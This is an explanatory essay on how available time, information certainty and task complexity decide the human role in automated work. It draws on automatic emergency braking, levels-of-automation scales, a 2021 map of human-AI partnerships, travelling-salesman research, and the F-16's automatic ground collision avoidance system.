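# How time pressure, information certainty and task complexity shape the human role in automated work

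## Time, certainty, complexity and the roles people hold in automated work

Automation seldom moves a whole job from people to machines at once. A machine may collect information while a person decides, act by itself while a person watches, or handle everything while a person fixes what goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied this division of labour since the mid-twentieth century, first in aviation and later in power stations, hospitals, cars and software. How well a person can do a given share of the work depends partly on the time available, the quality of the information and the complexity of the task.

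On an ordinary drive, the human role changes with time pressure, information certainty and task complexity. The driver has full say over the route but very little over an emergency stop. Before setting out, a navigation app can list the options, but the driver knows that one child gets carsick on mountain roads and that an aunt along the way would like a visit, and can take twenty minutes to decide. Two hours later, the car in front stops dead, and the driver's car may brake by itself. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US federal rule due to take effect in 2029, requires a system that detects an imminent collision, warns the driver by sound and light, and then applies the brakes. If the driver is already braking but too gently, the system adds force, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. Carmakers are not allowed to offer a switch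 that turns the system off, with a few exceptions such as for police cars and towing.

The arrangement works well enough that it is now nearly universal on new American cars. A January 2025 study by PARTS, a research partnership of government and carmakers, found that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes in half, according to NHTSA. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* reports up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. All 20 carmakers in a voluntary pledge have met its target of fitting the technology to at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by IIHS, an institute funded by insurers.

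### Available time and time pressure

Available time runs from the first usable sign of a problem to the last moment when a response can still help. That last moment usually comes well before the damage. In the federal tests with a stopped car ahead, the measured approach begins five seconds before the collision would happen, when the gap at 80 km/h is 111 metres. A car braking at about 1 g, close to the limit of the dry test track, needs about 25 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at 80 km/h. The brakes must therefore come on within about 3.9 seconds, or about 2.7 seconds with half the grip, as on a wet road.

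People are under time pressure when noticing, understanding, deciding and acting take nearly all of the available time, or more. Time pressure is different from speed. A pianist playing a well-rehearsed piece very fast is under no time pressure in this sense. A town can be under heavy time pressure even though nothing there happens quickly, for example if it needs eleven hours to evacuate and has twelve hours' warning of a flood.

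Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, define time pressure more loosely, as the urgency to decide within a limited period, and review its effects on people. Their attention narrows to the most striking cues, they consult each other less, and they fall back on rules of thumb. Experienced people's rules of thumb are often good, so relying on them need not lead to bad decisions. Stress can also begin well before the deadline, when people expect to be short of time.

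### Information certainty and surprise

Information certainty is how complete, reliable and unambiguous the information about a situation is. A camera behind a muddy windscreen gives incomplete information, and a radar echo that could come from a car or a metal plate on the road gives ambiguous information. Automatic braking has trouble with both time pressure and uncertain information. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 notice proposing to move the deadline from 2029 to 2031, NHTSA reports that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed, where there is less time, and in low light, where the sensors get less information.

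One kind of uncertainty is about when a known event will happen. An airline knows that engines fail but not which of its flights will lose one, so people can prepare for the failure in detail. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives an example from the take-off run. If an engine catches fire when the aircraft is already too fast to stop safely, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until 25 seconds have passed. The designers considered such a fire years earlier and judged that a bell at that moment would do the pilots more harm than good.

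The other kind of uncertainty is having no idea that an event could happen. A surprise, here, is an event that a system's plans, training or design did not provide for. Better sensors don't remove surprises, because every reading can be accurate while the situation as a whole matches nothing in the plan. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on flight-deck automation, notes that the autoflight systems of its day had programs for only a few reasonably probable emergencies, such as engine failure, and that safety in other adverse conditions depended on the pilots' skill. Automation works within fixed boundary conditions and can fail abruptly outside them.

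*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) explains why some such boundary is hard to avoid. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, considered a robot that moves about in the real world. It plans with an internal model that has to leave out most of the detail of its surroundings, and it can't predict exactly what each action will do because nobody has exact knowledge of the laws involved. Simon thought the robot could cope by correcting its model as new information comes in. But correction takes time, so a surprise that would be harmless if the robot had a week to respond may be deadly if it has five seconds.

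An event can also stop being a surprise once somebody has thought of it. For example, the braking standard has a test in which the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. The system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking beyond what the driver applies.

### Task complexity and well-structured tasks

Task complexity depends on how many interacting parts, competing goals and open boundaries a task has. It differs from difficulty: holding one's breath for four minutes is extremely difficult but hardly complex. A task can also become easier for machines without becoming less complex. In 1973 Simon wrote of the modest ability of the best chess programs. Programs now beat every human player, though the game's pieces and rules have not changed.

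Designing a house, Simon's main example, is complex in all three respects. The parts interact, so a good solution to one sub-problem can undo the solution to another, and the architect may not notice. The boundaries are open, since a new material or a new kind of roof may come up at any point. The goals also compete, and Simon gives an even better example of this in an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments took part, each with a fairly clear job (guns, engines, torpedoes, signals). Late in the process, they generally found that their requirements overlapped and that nobody could have the best of everything, so they met and worked out a compromise.

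The problems at the far end are those that Rittel and Webber (1973) named "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. These are questions of social policy that have no definitive description, in societies whose members disagree about what the public good is. More computing power does not obviously help when people disagree about the goal.

A well-structured task is one with a clear goal, known actions and predictable effects. This condenses a longer list of Simon's. In his version a problem is well structured to the extent that:

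- a definite test for a solution exists, and a machine can apply it;
- the start, the goal and every state in between can appear in one representation of the problem;
- so can every possible move;
- so can anything the solver may learn along the way;
- where the task involves the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of actions with complete accuracy;
- all of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

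Emergency braking meets the criteria for a well-structured problem rather well. The goal is to avoid contact, the action is to brake, and physics determines the result. It meets them best on the test track, where the federal standard specifies a dry, clean surface, no rain or fog, and tyres and brakes in a known condition. Simon argued that well-structured problems hardly ever occur in the world and that people produce them by tidying up messier ones. He also saw no sharp line between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A task may be well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large", as when an architect works out the heating for a house whose overall shape is still undecided. In route planning, finding the quickest way between two points on a map is a well-structured problem for a computer, but it is part of the ill-structured problem of deciding what a family wants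 from the day.

### What people do before, during and after

The possible human roles differ most usefully by when the person acts.

| When | Role | What the person does | Example on the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Advance instruction | Sets a limit, threshold or preference that the machine applies later | Choosing the gap that adaptive cruise control keeps to the car ahead |
| During | Acting, with or without advice | Does the task, perhaps on a machine's recommendation | Braking on hearing a collision warning |
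| During | In the loop | Decides or approves before the machine does anything | Accepting a new route that the app proposes |
| During | On the loop | Watches a machine that acts by itself, and can intervene | Supervising cruise control with a foot near the brake |
| During | Answering a request for help | Replies to a question from a machine that is unsure how to proceed | Telling the app whether a reported road closure is still there |
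| After | Repair and review | Puts things right, finds the cause, changes the instructions | Having a sensor replaced after the car braked for nothing |

One job can involve several of these roles, and different people may hold them. For example, a driver sets the following distance for cruise control, but engineers and regulators decided most of what the emergency brake will do before the driver bought the car.

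Advance instruction lets people exercise judgement when they have plenty of time. Neerincx and colleagues recommend several forms of it for teams of people and software agents, including "plays", which are rehearsed patterns of joint action modelled on a sports playbook, and work agreements about who may do what and who must inform whom. They also recommend that planners decide in advance when a person should step in, and hold debriefings afterwards. However, any advance instruction requires somebody to foresee the kind of event it is for.

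The watching role has a different weakness, which Johnson describes as responsibility without enough authority. The person overseeing the automation has to answer for the outcome but often doesn't have enough means to affect it. For example, they may not have enough time.

### The time budget

During an event, a person can help only if

**noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < available time**

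In a hypothetical case, an operator is supervising a warehouse robot that has begun to drift towards a loaded shelf. The operator needs 2 seconds to notice, 4 to understand what is wrong, 2 to decide and 1 to press the stop button, for a total of 9 seconds. The robot will knock the shelf down unless the operator presses the button within 8 seconds, so the shelf falls even though the operator is competent, attentive and in charge.

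An alarm that cuts noticing from 2 seconds to 1 brings the total to 8 seconds, which still leaves no margin. If the alarm also identifies the fault and cuts understanding from 4 seconds to 2, the total falls to 6 and the operator has a realistic chance of acting in time. A sensor that detects the drift 4 seconds earlier would raise the available time to 12 seconds. Someone can also instruct the robot in advance to halt whenever it comes within a metre of any shelf, so that the operator's reaction time no longer matters for this event.

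Aircraft collision warnings follow the same logic. When two planes are converging, a system called TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend. According to Inagaki, the pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, which is feasible because the system has already detected the threat and done most of the analysis. The pilots may disregard the advice if they are definitely sure it is wrong, but they have little time to reach that certainty.

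The four terms are a simplification. People begin to act before they fully understand, and an expert may recognise a situation and know the response in one step. Meeting the inequality also does not guarantee a good decision. Neerincx and colleagues describe a model in which people decide once the evidence reaches a threshold, and time pressure can lower that threshold, so they decide sooner and err more often. They may also save time by simply following the machine, which becomes automation bias when other evidence shows the machine is wrong.

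### Dividing the work, from Fitts to the four stages

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does and which a machine does. The usual starting point is a list from a 1951 aviation report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. The list compared people with the machines of 1951, and its entry on long-term storage is especially out of date. Inagaki describes three common methods of allocation: giving each function to whichever does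 it better, as with Fitts's list; automating whatever a machine can do and leaving people the rest; or choosing whichever is cheaper.

All three methods give a function wholly to one side or the other. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the ground in between as ten levels of automation. In the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, they run roughly as follows:

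1. The person does everything unaided.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
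10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Level 5 puts a person in the loop. Levels 6 and 7 come close to putting the person on the loop, although being informed afterwards is useful only if the person can still stop or reverse what the machine did. In the 1978 scale, as Johnson gives it, the computer at level 6 informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, while the later version allows a restricted time to veto it. This difference could greatly change the job of a supervisor who takes 9 seconds to react.

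A single level of automation is not enough to describe a system, because a machine may do nearly all of the sensing and none of the acting. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. TCAS monitors the surrounding traffic and identifies conflicts by itself, but Inagaki places it at level 4 for both decision and action because it recommends a manoeuvre but cannot fly one. Automatic emergency braking has a high level of automation at every stage. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across all four stages.

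Inagaki adds that designers should ask who does what *and when*. Airline pilots usually steer and manage the climb themselves at take-off, hand both tasks to the autopilot in cruise, and may take one or both back for the descent. No fixed allocation would suit the whole flight. The change can also come at a difficult moment. In one of Inagaki's cases, pilots have prepared an automatic landing from the south when a controller tells them to approach from the north instead because of strong winds. That runway has no equipment for automatic landings, and the approach to it crosses mountains. The pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly the harder approach by hand, under time pressure. A capability map published in 2021 offers one answer to the question of which roles suit which conditions.

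## A 2021 map of when people and machines should act

In *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership* (*IEEE Access*, 2021), Metcalfe, Perelman and two colleagues, all from the US Army Research Laboratory, propose assigning roles to people and machines based on available time, information certainty and task complexity. They call their proposal a landscape of human-AI partnership. Its core is a pair of maps showing how well people can do a task under different conditions.

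Much of the paper criticizes oversimple ideas about AI. An intelligent machine is more than a tool that lies still until someone picks it up, since an emergency brake can act before the driver has noticed anything. Treating the machine as a replacement for a person leaves nothing to discuss except who gets the job. Strengths also depend on conditions, though people like to treat them as fixed when dividing tasks, as Fitts's list did in 1951. A proofreader who catches nearly every mistake in an hour will miss most of them in a minute. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a later paper on military command, uses the map to argue likewise that roles should depend on the task and that lists of what people and machines do well are too narrow a guide.

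### Two maps of human capability

Metcalfe and colleagues draw one map for simple tasks and another for complex ones. Each map shows how well a person can do the task, with the time to respond increasing from left to right and the certainty of the information increasing from bottom to top.

On the simple map, the ground rises steadily to the north and east, and extra time or information never lowers the chance of success. Suppose someone has ten keys, one of which opens a door, and needs five seconds to try each. The chance of getting in is 50% with 25 seconds and 100% with 50 seconds. If the person knows that the right key is brass, and only four of the keys are, 20 seconds are enough.

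On the complex map, more information can stop helping. In a wedding seating plan, for example, 10 guests form 45 pairs who might not get on, and 40 guests form 780, so the planner's work grows much faster than the guest list. The goals also compete, since the seat that suits an uncle may be bad for everyone near him. The planner can keep only a few of these facts in mind at once. Learning that two cousins have fallen out may even make the plan worse, if the planner focuses on them and forgets that the grandmother can't manage stairs.

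People usually cope with too much information by ignoring most of it and relying on rules of thumb, according to Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*. If the rule of thumb already uses the facts that matter most, further facts add little. More information can also leave a person less certain, as when someone deciding whether to hire a tent reads a fifth weather forecast that contradicts the other four.

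### Six partnerships

Metcalfe and colleagues describe six kinds of partnership, each suited to a different region of the map. Kaleb McDowell, the fourth author, later led a paper on military planning that helps to make them concrete. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, imagine planning software for army headquarters and include fictional accounts by the soldiers who use it. Their paper contains an example of every partnership:

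1. A person sets a bias in advance. This belongs where there is too little time for anyone to respond during the event. Staff could tell the software beforehand to give more weight to the danger to their own soldiers, or to stay 800 to 1,000 metres above mountains.
2. The machine alerts a person. This belongs where there is time for a quick response but none to lose on noticing the problem. A fictional major learns from an alert that the enemy is jamming communications, much earlier than anyone expected.
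3. The machine proposes options. Here the person has time to choose a plan but not to work one out from scratch, and the information is good enough for the machine to compare plans. The software offers the major three, ordered by their expected chance of success.
4. Both build up information. This suits cases where there is time but the information is poor. A fictional staff sergeant compares battlefield images and sound recordings with the machine's interpretation of them.
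5. The machine explains. Here there is more information than a person can digest, and enough time to ask about it. The major asks how the two best plans differ and learns that one is more cautious but would achieve only part of the mission.
6. Both adapt over years. The sergeant began by checking whether the machine had recognised simple targets. As the machines improved, the sergeant moved on to judging things like danger across whole phases of an operation.

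Four of the six need a person during the event. In the first, the person has done the work beforehand, and in the last, people and machines change between events.

The regions overlap more than the map's six labels suggest. The major gets an alert, a list of options and an explanation within minutes, while rockets are landing. The explanation is still useful because it answers a single question in a few sentences. A quick explanation can fit into a region where a longer one would be dangerous.

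### A driver with three aids

In Metcalfe and colleagues' driving example, a driver and three narrow driving aids together cover more of the map than the driver alone. The driver covers a wide area, because a competent driver with a clear view and a few seconds to spare can respond sensibly to almost anything. Each aid covers a small area, and none could drive the car. The aids might be an emergency brake for when there is too little time, a blind-spot warning for when the driver lacks information, and a navigation app for comparing more routes than anyone could hold in mind.

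In the simplest version of such a team, whoever is best at a given point on the map does the work there:

**team capability at each point = the highest capability of any member at that point**

In a hypothetical case, one second before a collision, the driver can avoid 5 crashes in 100 and the automatic brake can avoid 60. Ten seconds before a more unusual danger, such as a loose horse on the road, the driver can avoid 95 in 100 and the brake 40. Always using the better of the two would avoid 60 in the first situation and 95 in the second. Combining them might avoid even more crashes if they had different information.

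Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and slightly larger for decision tasks. Working together improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI made its results 0.54 standard deviations worse. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, still describe teams that beat both of their members as rare.

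A likely reason is that someone in the team has to judge, case by case, which member to trust. Drivers don't have to make that judgement with an automatic emergency brake, which may be why the brake works so well in practice. Driving therefore makes partnership look easier than it is in jobs where a person has to weigh the machine's advice.

### People, computers and the travelling salesman

Metcalfe and colleagues use the travelling-salesman problem to show that people can do well where computers struggle. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. There are 12 round trips through 5 places, 181,440 through 10, and more than 40 billion through 15. With 30 places, a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe to check them all. A person shown the 30 places as dots can draw a decent route in about a minute.

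The human data in this comparison are sound. Dry and colleagues asked 40 people to draw tours through 12 sets of 10 to 120 dots, with no time limit. With more than 70 dots, the tours were about 11% longer than the best ones the researchers' software found. Each extra dot added about 1.7 seconds, so a tour of 120 dots took roughly three and a half minutes, including clicking and dragging the mouse. A second group of 70 people had much the same pattern of times.

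People seem to manage this by breaking the problem up visually. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), the abstract of a research talk, they group the dots into clusters, find a path through each cluster and then join the paths. Participants marked clusters in a set of dots and also drew a tour through the same dots. In 52% of trials, the tour followed the person's own clusters perfectly.

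The comparison is misleading about computers, because software for this problem doesn't check every route. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a route that takes about 178 days to walk, and a proof that no other order of stops would save even a second. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The method behind the proof first allows the salesman to be split at a fork in the road, with half taking each branch. It then adds rules that every real tour must obey, until the fractions disappear or the remaining possibilities are few enough to search.

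Finding a good route took far less time than proving which route was shortest. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* recounts that Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in route-finding software, had a route less than 0.1% longer than the shortest possible within an hour of receiving the data. By the next day he had one that later turned out to be the shortest. The whole project took three months and about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

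Software already had this ability before the map was published. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* records that researchers solved a problem with 85,900 points, from the design of a computer chip, in 2005 and 2006. Metcalfe and colleagues could have compared people with that software in 2021, and the people's tours would have been much longer.

People and computers did work together in the Korean project, though differently from how the dots suggest. The researchers no longer looked for the route themselves but worked on how the computer should search for it. For a smaller tour of 2,141 stops in the city of Daejeon, they could start the program and wait. For the full tour of 81,998 stops, they changed the method during the run, switching between ways of tightening the proof and testing new ones. They based these changes on the gap between the best known tour and the shortest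 length that the computer had not yet ruled out.

The travelling salesman problem is also a poor example of the kind of complexity that matters in most jobs. Its parts interact strongly, but it has one goal and a closed list of stops, so it is well-structured in Simon's sense. Planning the seating for a wedding would make a better case for human judgement.

### Heights that nobody has measured

Metcalfe and colleagues drew both maps from theory. They did not use experiments to set the height of the ground at any point, or the place where extra information stops helping. To measure a map, researchers would have to give many people the same task under several time limits and with several qualities of information, then repeat this with a more complex task. Dry and colleagues come close to measuring one edge of the map, where information is complete and time is unlimited, but their results can't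 show how much worse the tours get when people have only ten seconds.

The lack of measurements matters most near the borders between partnerships. Nobody needs data to know that a person can't veto an action in a tenth of a second or that a committee can discuss a plan for a year. But a designer can't use the map to work out whether 20 seconds is enough for a tired operator to compare three options. A time budget for that operator, with a measured time for each step, would be more useful.

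### Cummings's ladder from skill to expertise

An earlier scheme, in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014), ties the human role to uncertainty alone. It takes the engineer Jens Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour, based on skill, rules and knowledge, and adds a fourth based on expertise. Uncertainty rises from skill to expertise, and as it rises the advantage shifts from computers to people.

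| Behaviour | What it takes | Example from flying | Degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Correcting small errors almost automatically | Holding height, heading and speed | Best candidate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Picking the right procedure and following it | Looking up an engine warning in the manual | Possible, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Working out a plan from an understanding of the situation | Deciding whether a damaged plane can reach a runway | Some, to organise and filter data |
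| Expertise | Judging well in very different and uncertain conditions | Drawing on experience of many past failures | People lead, with the machine as a teammate |

Cummings argues that computers should often take over skill-based work because people are badly suited to doing it for long. They struggle to pay full attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their muscles take about half a second to respond. Self-driving trucks in mines, by contrast, drive so consistently that engineers have to program in some variation to keep them from following exactly the same tracks and wearing ruts into the road.

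All this depends on reliable sensors, and a task can move up the ladder when they fail. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice caused the plane's air-pressure system to give the pilots false readings. Keeping the aircraft steady is normally a skill-based task, but now the crew had to work out which readings to believe. Cummings attributes the crash to the pilots' lack of the knowledge and expertise needed to cope with the uncertainty.

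At the middle levels, Cummings expects the most benefit from people and computers working together. A route planner can calculate the quickest path but may not have data on an accident or a storm. In an experiment where one operator controlled several robots on a search, results were up to 50% better when the operator coached the automation than when it ran on its own.

On the 2021 map, people do worse as information becomes less certain, which is exactly when they should take over according to this ladder. Both can be true, because the map shows how well people do and the ladder shows how they compare with computers. Suppose that with clear information a person gets 80 cases in 100 right and a computer gets 95. If poor information lowers the person's score to 50 and the computer's to 30, the person is now the better choice despite doing worse than before.

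The map and Cummings's ladder differ mainly in how they treat time. Cummings notes that under time pressure a good-enough answer now is often better than a perfect one later, but the ladder doesn't include time. It therefore assigns a highly uncertain event to a human expert even if the event will be over in one second. On the map, a person can contribute to such an event only by setting a bias in advance. The map is more realistic for a one-second event, but people often don't foresee highly uncertain events, so they won't have set a bias for them. With 30 seconds, the ladder looks better, because an expert may recognise what is happening without comparing every possible plan.

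### The machine side keeps changing

Both schemes are more reliable about people than about machines. The half-second lag in human muscles will be the same in 2030 as it was in 2014, but computers have changed a great deal since then. Cummings wrote that computers could not reason from knowledge "for now", and cited a celebrated image-recognition system with an accuracy of 15.8%. AI systems now write large programs from a request in plain English, which takes much more than following rules. Metcalfe and colleagues wrote a year before ChatGPT came out, so their remarks about what AI can't do describe older systems.

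This affects the complex map more than the simple one. Better AI does not weaken the case for assigning a region to people when there is too little time to replace them with a slower colleague, or when they must live with the result. But the case may no longer hold where it depends on machines being unable to interpret a photograph or write a sensible plan. In 2024, McDowell and colleagues predicted that technology would take over more and more sub-tasks and shift the interactions on the map, making it difficult, and perhaps inappropriate, to fix one type of partnership for the future.

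### Choosing the AI's role by uncertainty, complexity or risk

Some later researchers have tried to turn such ideas into a procedure. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, presents a scoring sheet with 18 criteria that leads to one of three recommendations: automation, in which the AI does the whole task; augmentation, in which it supports a person who decides; or collaboration, in which person and AI go back and forth until they reach a decision.

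An answer scores 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favours collaboration. Uncertainty that people can manage favours keeping a person involved, while uncertainty they can't manage favours collaboration. The researchers then multiply each score by a weight. High stakes have a weight of 3, and each kind of complexity has a weight of 1.

Irons and colleagues tried the sheet on nine scientific tasks. Photographing museum specimens scored 16, by far the lowest, which made it a job for automation even though the researchers had marked it as high-stakes. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30 and were assigned to augmentation. The other three scored 35. One was choosing the next set of conditions for growing a protein crystal, which takes a lot of trial and error because nobody can predict which conditions will work. This fits the 2021 map well,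 since the person and the machine have time to build the missing information together.

The scores are rough. Two researchers rated each task, and in about 20% of cases they initially gave opposite answers, such as yes and no. The weights also came from the researchers' judgement. A different team could easily have put a task that scored 30 in the next group.

Afroogh and colleagues sort tasks by risk and complexity instead. AI should work on its own when both are low, as in approving a routine request for time off, and assist people with tasks in the middle. When both are high, as in a difficult medical diagnosis, it should act as an adversary that looks for flaws in a person's reasoning. This last role has no clear counterpart among the six partnerships, because an adversary gives people reasons to doubt what they already believe rather than helping them understand what the machine has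 found.

Afroogh and colleagues disagree most sharply with the map about uncertain cases. Drawing on work by Dai and Singh about the order in which patients see an AI and a specialist, they recommend using AI to screen low-risk patients and to give a second opinion on high-risk ones. They advise against using it for medium-risk patients, whose condition is the most uncertain. Irons and colleagues would lean towards more interaction with the AI in such cases, and on the map the uncertainty would be a reason for people and machines to gather information together. The advice is also hard to reconcile with another claim in the same paper, that nothing justifies leaving people to work entirely without AI.

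The two recommendations may suit different kinds of uncertainty. A scientist who doesn't know which conditions will produce a crystal can run another experiment, and an AI can help choose it. A doctor with an ambiguous scan may gain nothing from an AI that can't resolve the ambiguity either but still gives an answer. A designer needs to know whether the AI can bring in new evidence or only offer another opinion about the existing evidence, but none of these schemes is based on that distinction.

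Time matters less in the later schemes than on the 2021 map. Irons and colleagues ask whether a task needs to take less time, and treat a yes as a reason to automate, but they don't ask how long a person has to respond. Afroogh and colleagues leave time to future research. Turchi and colleagues list time sensitivity and information certainty among many factors for designers to consider, and note that urgent decisions leave little room for dialogue with an AI, but they don't use these factors to assign roles. The omission does little harm in growing crystals or photographing specimens, where nobody has to respond within seconds. In a cockpit, it could lead a designer to require a dialogue with the machine when the pilot has time for only one hand movement.

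## Automatic ground recovery, the 737 MAX and the Hudson landing

Sometimes a pilot can't move even one hand. Major Luke O'Sullivan, an F-16 instructor, was flying with a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, which makes the body weigh over eight times as much as usual. O'Sullivan watched the student's jet drop from above three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. It was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when it rolled upright and climbed. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, O'Sullivan couldn't tell at first whether the student had woken up in time or the aircraft had recovered automatically. Video from the cockpit display showed that the recovery was automatic.

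### A fighter that recovers itself

The software that flew the recovery is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The US Air Force has had it on F-16s since 2014. The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, reports that F-35s have had it since 2019. It deals with one kind of accident, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such accidents cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

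The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but shelved it. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, went back through the accident reports and added the hours flown, which the earlier analysis had left out. According to Shapiro, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots were incapacitated or took longer to react than their time budget allowed, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

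The system works in five steps, which Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out:

1. The computer predicts an escape. From the jet's position, speed, weight and available thrust, it calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a straight climb.
2. It scans a stored map of the terrain around that path and keeps only the highest point at each distance. The result is a side view of the worst ground the jet could meet.
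3. It compares the two, with a margin for errors in the navigation, the map and the autopilot.
4. While the escape path clears the ground, the computer does nothing. When the path is about to stop clearing it, the autopilot takes control and flies the escape.
5. Once the jet is climbing safely, the pilot gets control back.

The computer therefore checks whether the jet could still avoid hitting the ground, rather than whether it is heading toward it. A pilot attacking a ground target flies toward the ground deliberately and can pull out later.

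Skoog's team measured the remaining margin in seconds because height alone doesn't show how long a pilot can wait. Suppose a jet is 1,200 metres above flat ground, flying at 200 metres per second. In a 30-degree dive, a 5-g pull-out at constant speed takes about 130 metres of height, so the pilot can wait almost 11 seconds before starting it. In a vertical dive, the same pull-out takes about 910 metres, which leaves about 1.5 seconds.

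The designers also chose roughly that last figure as the point where the system takes over from the pilot. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on the system, told Aviation Today (2018) that according to extensive tests, 1.5 seconds was the last point at which an alert pilot could still prevent a crash. A pilot who has done nothing by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

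### Why it waits

Automatic ground recovery waits until the last instant because an earlier recovery would often be unnecessary. Fighter pilots fly low through valleys, dive at targets and fly close to each other. A system that pulled up five seconds early would ruin many of these manoeuvres, and a sudden 5-g climb can endanger an aircraft flying just above.

The designers' first aim was to do no harm, for example by never exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second was not to interfere with the mission, and the third was to prevent collisions. Pilots can refuse to use a system that keeps interrupting them, and then it can't prevent collisions. According to Service to America Medals, pilots resisted at first because they didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts. The first rescue, a few weeks after installation, changed many minds.

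Needless recoveries have been rare. One pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three in 1,000 hours of flying by his unit. Early users also complained about recoveries while they were firing guns at ground targets. These tended to happen when the pilots approached slow and shallow or very fast and steep.

The late recovery depends on an accurate terrain map, though the system needs no extra sensors. In the Air Force thesis *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests*, Trombetta (2016) notes that an older collection of terrain data had vertical errors of hundreds of feet in places. Radar data that a space shuttle crew gathered in 2000 are accurate to about 9 metres. They often record treetops as the ground, which is an error on the safe side.

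Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that the pilot can override but that works without any action from the pilot. The pilot can also start a recovery manually, which helps someone who is conscious but has lost track of which way is up. Inagaki describes a version that first warns the pilot to pull up and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond, and places it at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. If the pilot is unconscious, it is effectively at level 10. All the human judgement is then in the instructions set beforehand, such as the choice of a 5-g pull and the ranking of the three aims.

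Automatic ground recovery has worked well in tests and in service. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in the test programme that ended in 2010. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures as minimums when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Nobody can prove that every one of these pilots would have died without the system, but the total already exceeds the ten lives the Air Force once expected it to save over the remaining service life of its F-16s. The US Navy is about to install it on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.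 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Why airliners only warn

Airliners have ground warnings but no automatic recovery of this kind. In 2018 Flynn expected them to get such a system soon. He thought it would not be technically hard, but someone at Airbus disagreed. A Boeing spokesperson told Aviation Today that the company saw no safety or economic benefit in it, and that its philosophy was for the pilot to stay in full control during such manoeuvres.

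Automatic ground recovery is technically harder for heavy aircraft than for fighters. An F-16 has so much thrust that it can nearly always escape by climbing. A heavy aircraft may not be able to climb over the mountain in front of it and may have to turn. Trombetta's test software therefore calculated three or five escape paths at once, waited until all of them led into the ground, and then chose the one that had stayed clear the longest.

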